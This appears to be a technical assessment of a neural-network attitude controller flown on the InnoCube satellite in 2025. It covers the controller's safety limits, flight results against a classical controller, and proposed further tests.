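The team listed the ways an experiment could endanger the mission and used the list to decide what the network must not be allowed to do. Three involved fast rotation, which can bend the four flexible antenna rods and disrupt radio contact and solar charging. The other two were an orientation in which the main antenna has a blind spot and a network file that causes a software error.

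The resulting safety cage consists of the fixed limits on wheel speed and acceleration, and a monitor that checks sensor readings and actuator states against rules sent from the ground. If a reading breaks a rule, the satellite switches off the active controller and enters an idle state, in which it sends no commands to its actuators. It turns the wheels off after a set time, and an operator has to reset the system before the next experiment. The cage also works with the classical controller.

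The wheel-speed limit is the stronger protection because it bounds the body rate whatever the network's weights are. If the satellite starts at rest with its wheels stopped, it can turn only as fast as the wheels' momentum allows. With the inertias from the team's simulator, the later limits allow up to 24°/s about the long axis and 12°/s about the other two. The first flight's limit of 500 rpm would have kept the long axis below 18°/s, within the 20°/s limit on body rate. Relaxing it to 700 rpm removed this guarantee and left the monitor to enforce the body-rate limit. If the monitor checks once a second, the rate can rise by another 3.5°/s before the monitor acts. A wheel-speed limit of 570 rpm would restore the guarantee for a start at rest.

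These figures need checking because the simulator's wheel inertia may be too high. It implies a momentum of 98 mNms at 16,400 rpm, but the team specifies a maximum of 30 mNms for the wheels. If the wheels reach that maximum only at 16,400 rpm, their inertia is less than a third of the simulator's value, and all the limits above are safe. An assessor could settle this from the published flight data by comparing how much the wheel speeds and body rates change during a turn.

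Idling is safe for InnoCube because the satellite can survive without attitude control. It has solar panels on all four long sides, so it gains more energy than it uses even while tumbling. The radio link was stronger than expected, and operators could avoid the antenna's blind spot by commanding a new attitude. Switching off the wheels also tends to slow the satellite's rotation, since they return the momentum they took from it, leaving only the momentum added by outside disturbances.

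An aircraft has no equivalent of InnoCube's idle state. A quadrotor that stops its motors falls 20 m in two seconds, so its monitor has to hand control to a backup that can fly it. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish guardrails that only prevent a particular danger from those that switch to a controller able to finish the mission. InnoCube's idle state only prevents a danger. They also suggest that early experiments in space have concentrated on attitude control because it is easier to train and safer to test than control of the satellite's path.

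### Flights from October to December 2025

The University of Würzburg's announcement of a world first concerned the original network, which turned the satellite during a radio pass on 30 October 2025. The retrained network and the classical controller flew in December. In the table, a manoeuvre counts as settled once the error on every axis has stayed below 1° for at least 15 seconds:

| Date | Controller | Manoeuvres | Settled | Time to settle |
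|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October | Original network | 1 | 1 | 114 s |
| 13 December | Retrained network | 1 | 1 | 58 s |
| 15 December | Retrained network | 6, all different | 6 | 52 to 124 s |
| 15 December | Classical | 6, all different | 2 | 78 and 134 s |
| 15 December | Classical | 7, mostly identical | 3 | 66 to 74 s |
| 17 December | Retrained network | 7, mostly identical | 7 | 44 to 96 s |

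The first manoeuvre in each series began from wherever the satellite was pointing. Before each later manoeuvre, the operators reset the satellite's estimate of its attitude to a chosen value, to give the controller the error they wanted it to correct. In the series of mostly identical manoeuvres, the required turn was 120°.

In October, the original network's average errors after settling were 0.20° in yaw, 0.44° in pitch and 0.00° in roll. On 17 December, the retrained network's average error was at most 0.13° on any axis, and its largest momentary error was 0.91°.

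The wheels behaved worse than the simulator had assumed. After power-on, each could take up to about 20 seconds to respond to commands, and the three did not start together. During one turn on 8 December, a wheel twice failed to respond near zero speed and then changed speed abruptly, and the satellite took 132 seconds to settle. In a separate wheel test, a measured speed jumped by about 185 rpm although the satellite's motion did not change. The team had not included any of these faults in training and chose not to add them afterwards, because it wanted to show that the network could handle them without being trained on them.

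Djebko and colleagues later simulated the flights of 17 December from their actual starting states. The six identical turns took 36 to 38 seconds in the simulator and 44 to 96 seconds in orbit. Most of the spread in orbit therefore comes from something the simulator doesn't model, and the wheels are the most likely cause.

### Did retraining improve the controller?

The flights do not show that the retrained network is faster, although its turns took less time. The original network had to turn the satellite by 149°, with half the wheel acceleration available in December. Even with perfect control, a turn of that size from rest about a fixed axis would have taken roughly 36 seconds, compared with 19 seconds for the 120° turn in December. The original network took about 3.1 times this minimum. The retrained one averaged 69 seconds over its six identical turns, or 3.6 times the minimum. This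 rough comparison does not show that the original was better, because it relies on a single flight of the original network, which had a different starting rate.

In a paired test in orbit, the operators would alternate the two network files on the same turn, under the same limits. The settling times of the six identical turns have a standard deviation of about 22 seconds. To measure the average difference to within 10 seconds, with 95 per cent confidence, the operators would need about 39 turns with each file, which would take 13 sessions at six usable turns per session. Leaving the wheels running between turns would remove the random start-up delays and might reduce the number of sessions.

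Testing should begin in simulation, which is cheaper. Both versions should fly from the same few thousand starting conditions with the same random seeds. The simulator should include the wheels' delays, dead spots and false speed readings, even if the team leaves these faults out of training. Without them, it predicts barely half the real settling time.

### Does it respect the new rate limit?

The safety cage did not intervene in the retrained network's 13 manoeuvres on 15 and 17 December, but this is weak evidence. The upper limit on the intervention rate is still 21 per cent, and six of the 13 manoeuvres were the same turn. The original network did not trigger the cage either, so the intervention record shows no difference between the two networks.

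Manoeuvres about the long axis are more informative than the others because, according to the calculation above, the wheel-speed limits allow a violation only about that axis. Two of the six different manoeuvres on 15 December were half turns about almost exactly that axis, and the retrained network completed both. The original network's published flight was mostly about another axis. Simulating half turns about the long axis with both versions, and recording the peak rate, would show whether the new penalties worked.

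Proving a property of the whole closed loop is probably not feasible, because attitude, body rates and wheel speeds already make nine state variables and the network also uses values from the previous second. Engineers could instead try to prove that the network alone never commands further acceleration in the same direction when the satellite is turning faster than 10°/s about an axis. They would need a verifier that supports SiLU, the smooth activation function in this network. Lowering the long-axis wheel limit to 570 rpm would be much simpler and would cover every future update, provided the satellite starts at rest and the inertia values are correct.

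### How accurately does it point?

The reported errors show how closely the satellite held its attitude as measured by its gyroscope. InnoCube has no star camera, and the team did not use its sun sensors in these experiments because combining them with the magnetometer did not yet give accurate continuous results. A gyroscope error of 0.01°/s adds up to about 1° in 100 seconds, and this would not show up in the controller's data or the reported statistics. The operators would need an independent reference, such as a star camera on a later satellite, to support a claim about true pointing.

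The gyroscope may be good enough for comparing controllers if its error stays similar between flights. But the averages cover only the period after settling, so a version that took much longer to reach the target could still have excellent averages. An assessor should also compare settling times and failures to settle.

Ten of the controller's 39 inputs depend on the magnetic field, which matters to the magnetorquers but has little to do with commanding the wheels. Retraining may have left the wheel commands sensitive to these inputs. To check, engineers could feed both versions of the controller recorded observations with a faulty magnetometer reading and measure how much the commands change. They could then run the cases with the largest changes in closed-loop simulation.

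### Is it better than the classical controller?

With a tolerance of 1°, the retrained network settled in every manoeuvre and the classical controller settled in five of 13. To settle every time, the classical controller would have needed a tolerance of 1.8° in one series and 2.0° in the other. However, its engineers had tuned it for a mission whose strictest pointing requirement was 17°. Djebko and colleagues say the comparison does not show the best either method can do.

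The classical controller's readable gains suggest a reason for its error. In the simulator, a wheel can't produce less than 0.015 mNm of torque, or an acceleration of 2.5 rpm/s. On the long axis, the classical controller commands less than this for any error below about 2.2°, so the wheel may not respond at all. On the other two axes, this happens only below about 0.4°. The largest errors in orbit were in roll, which fits this explanation if roll means rotation about the long axis. If so, raising one gain might remove most of the difference between the two controllers, although the engineers would have to check the damping again. For a fair comparison, they would first retune the classical controller for 1°, then fly both controllers on the same turns.

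### The function given up on purpose

The retrained network no longer manages the wheels' momentum. The team made this choice openly, and it suited 15-minute experiments. But the wheels now start at rest and spend much of their time at speeds where they respond badly, which the original design was meant to avoid. This probably caused at least some of the slow turns in December.

Longer operation could also push a wheel past its speed limit. The satellite's uncancelled magnetism, about 0.11 Am², produces a torque of up to 0.0033 mNm in a field of 30 microtesla. If this torque always acted in the same direction, a wheel would have to gain about 500 rpm in 15 minutes to resist it. That is within the limits, but after half an hour the wheel could need more than the 700 rpm allowed on the long axis. It could then no longer hold the satellite's attitude.

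Djebko and colleagues next plan to demonstrate momentum management in longer experiments. According to *Kleiner Unisatellit seit einem Jahr im Erdorbit* (2026), a student team at TU Berlin was due to take over the satellite after the scientific mission ended in June 2026, so further flights may depend on them. Whoever restores momentum management should treat the combined controller as a new update. Every simulated turn in the retraining started with the wheels at rest, so engineers would first have to test whether the part of the controller that commands the wheels can still turn the satellite when they start at 500 rpm.
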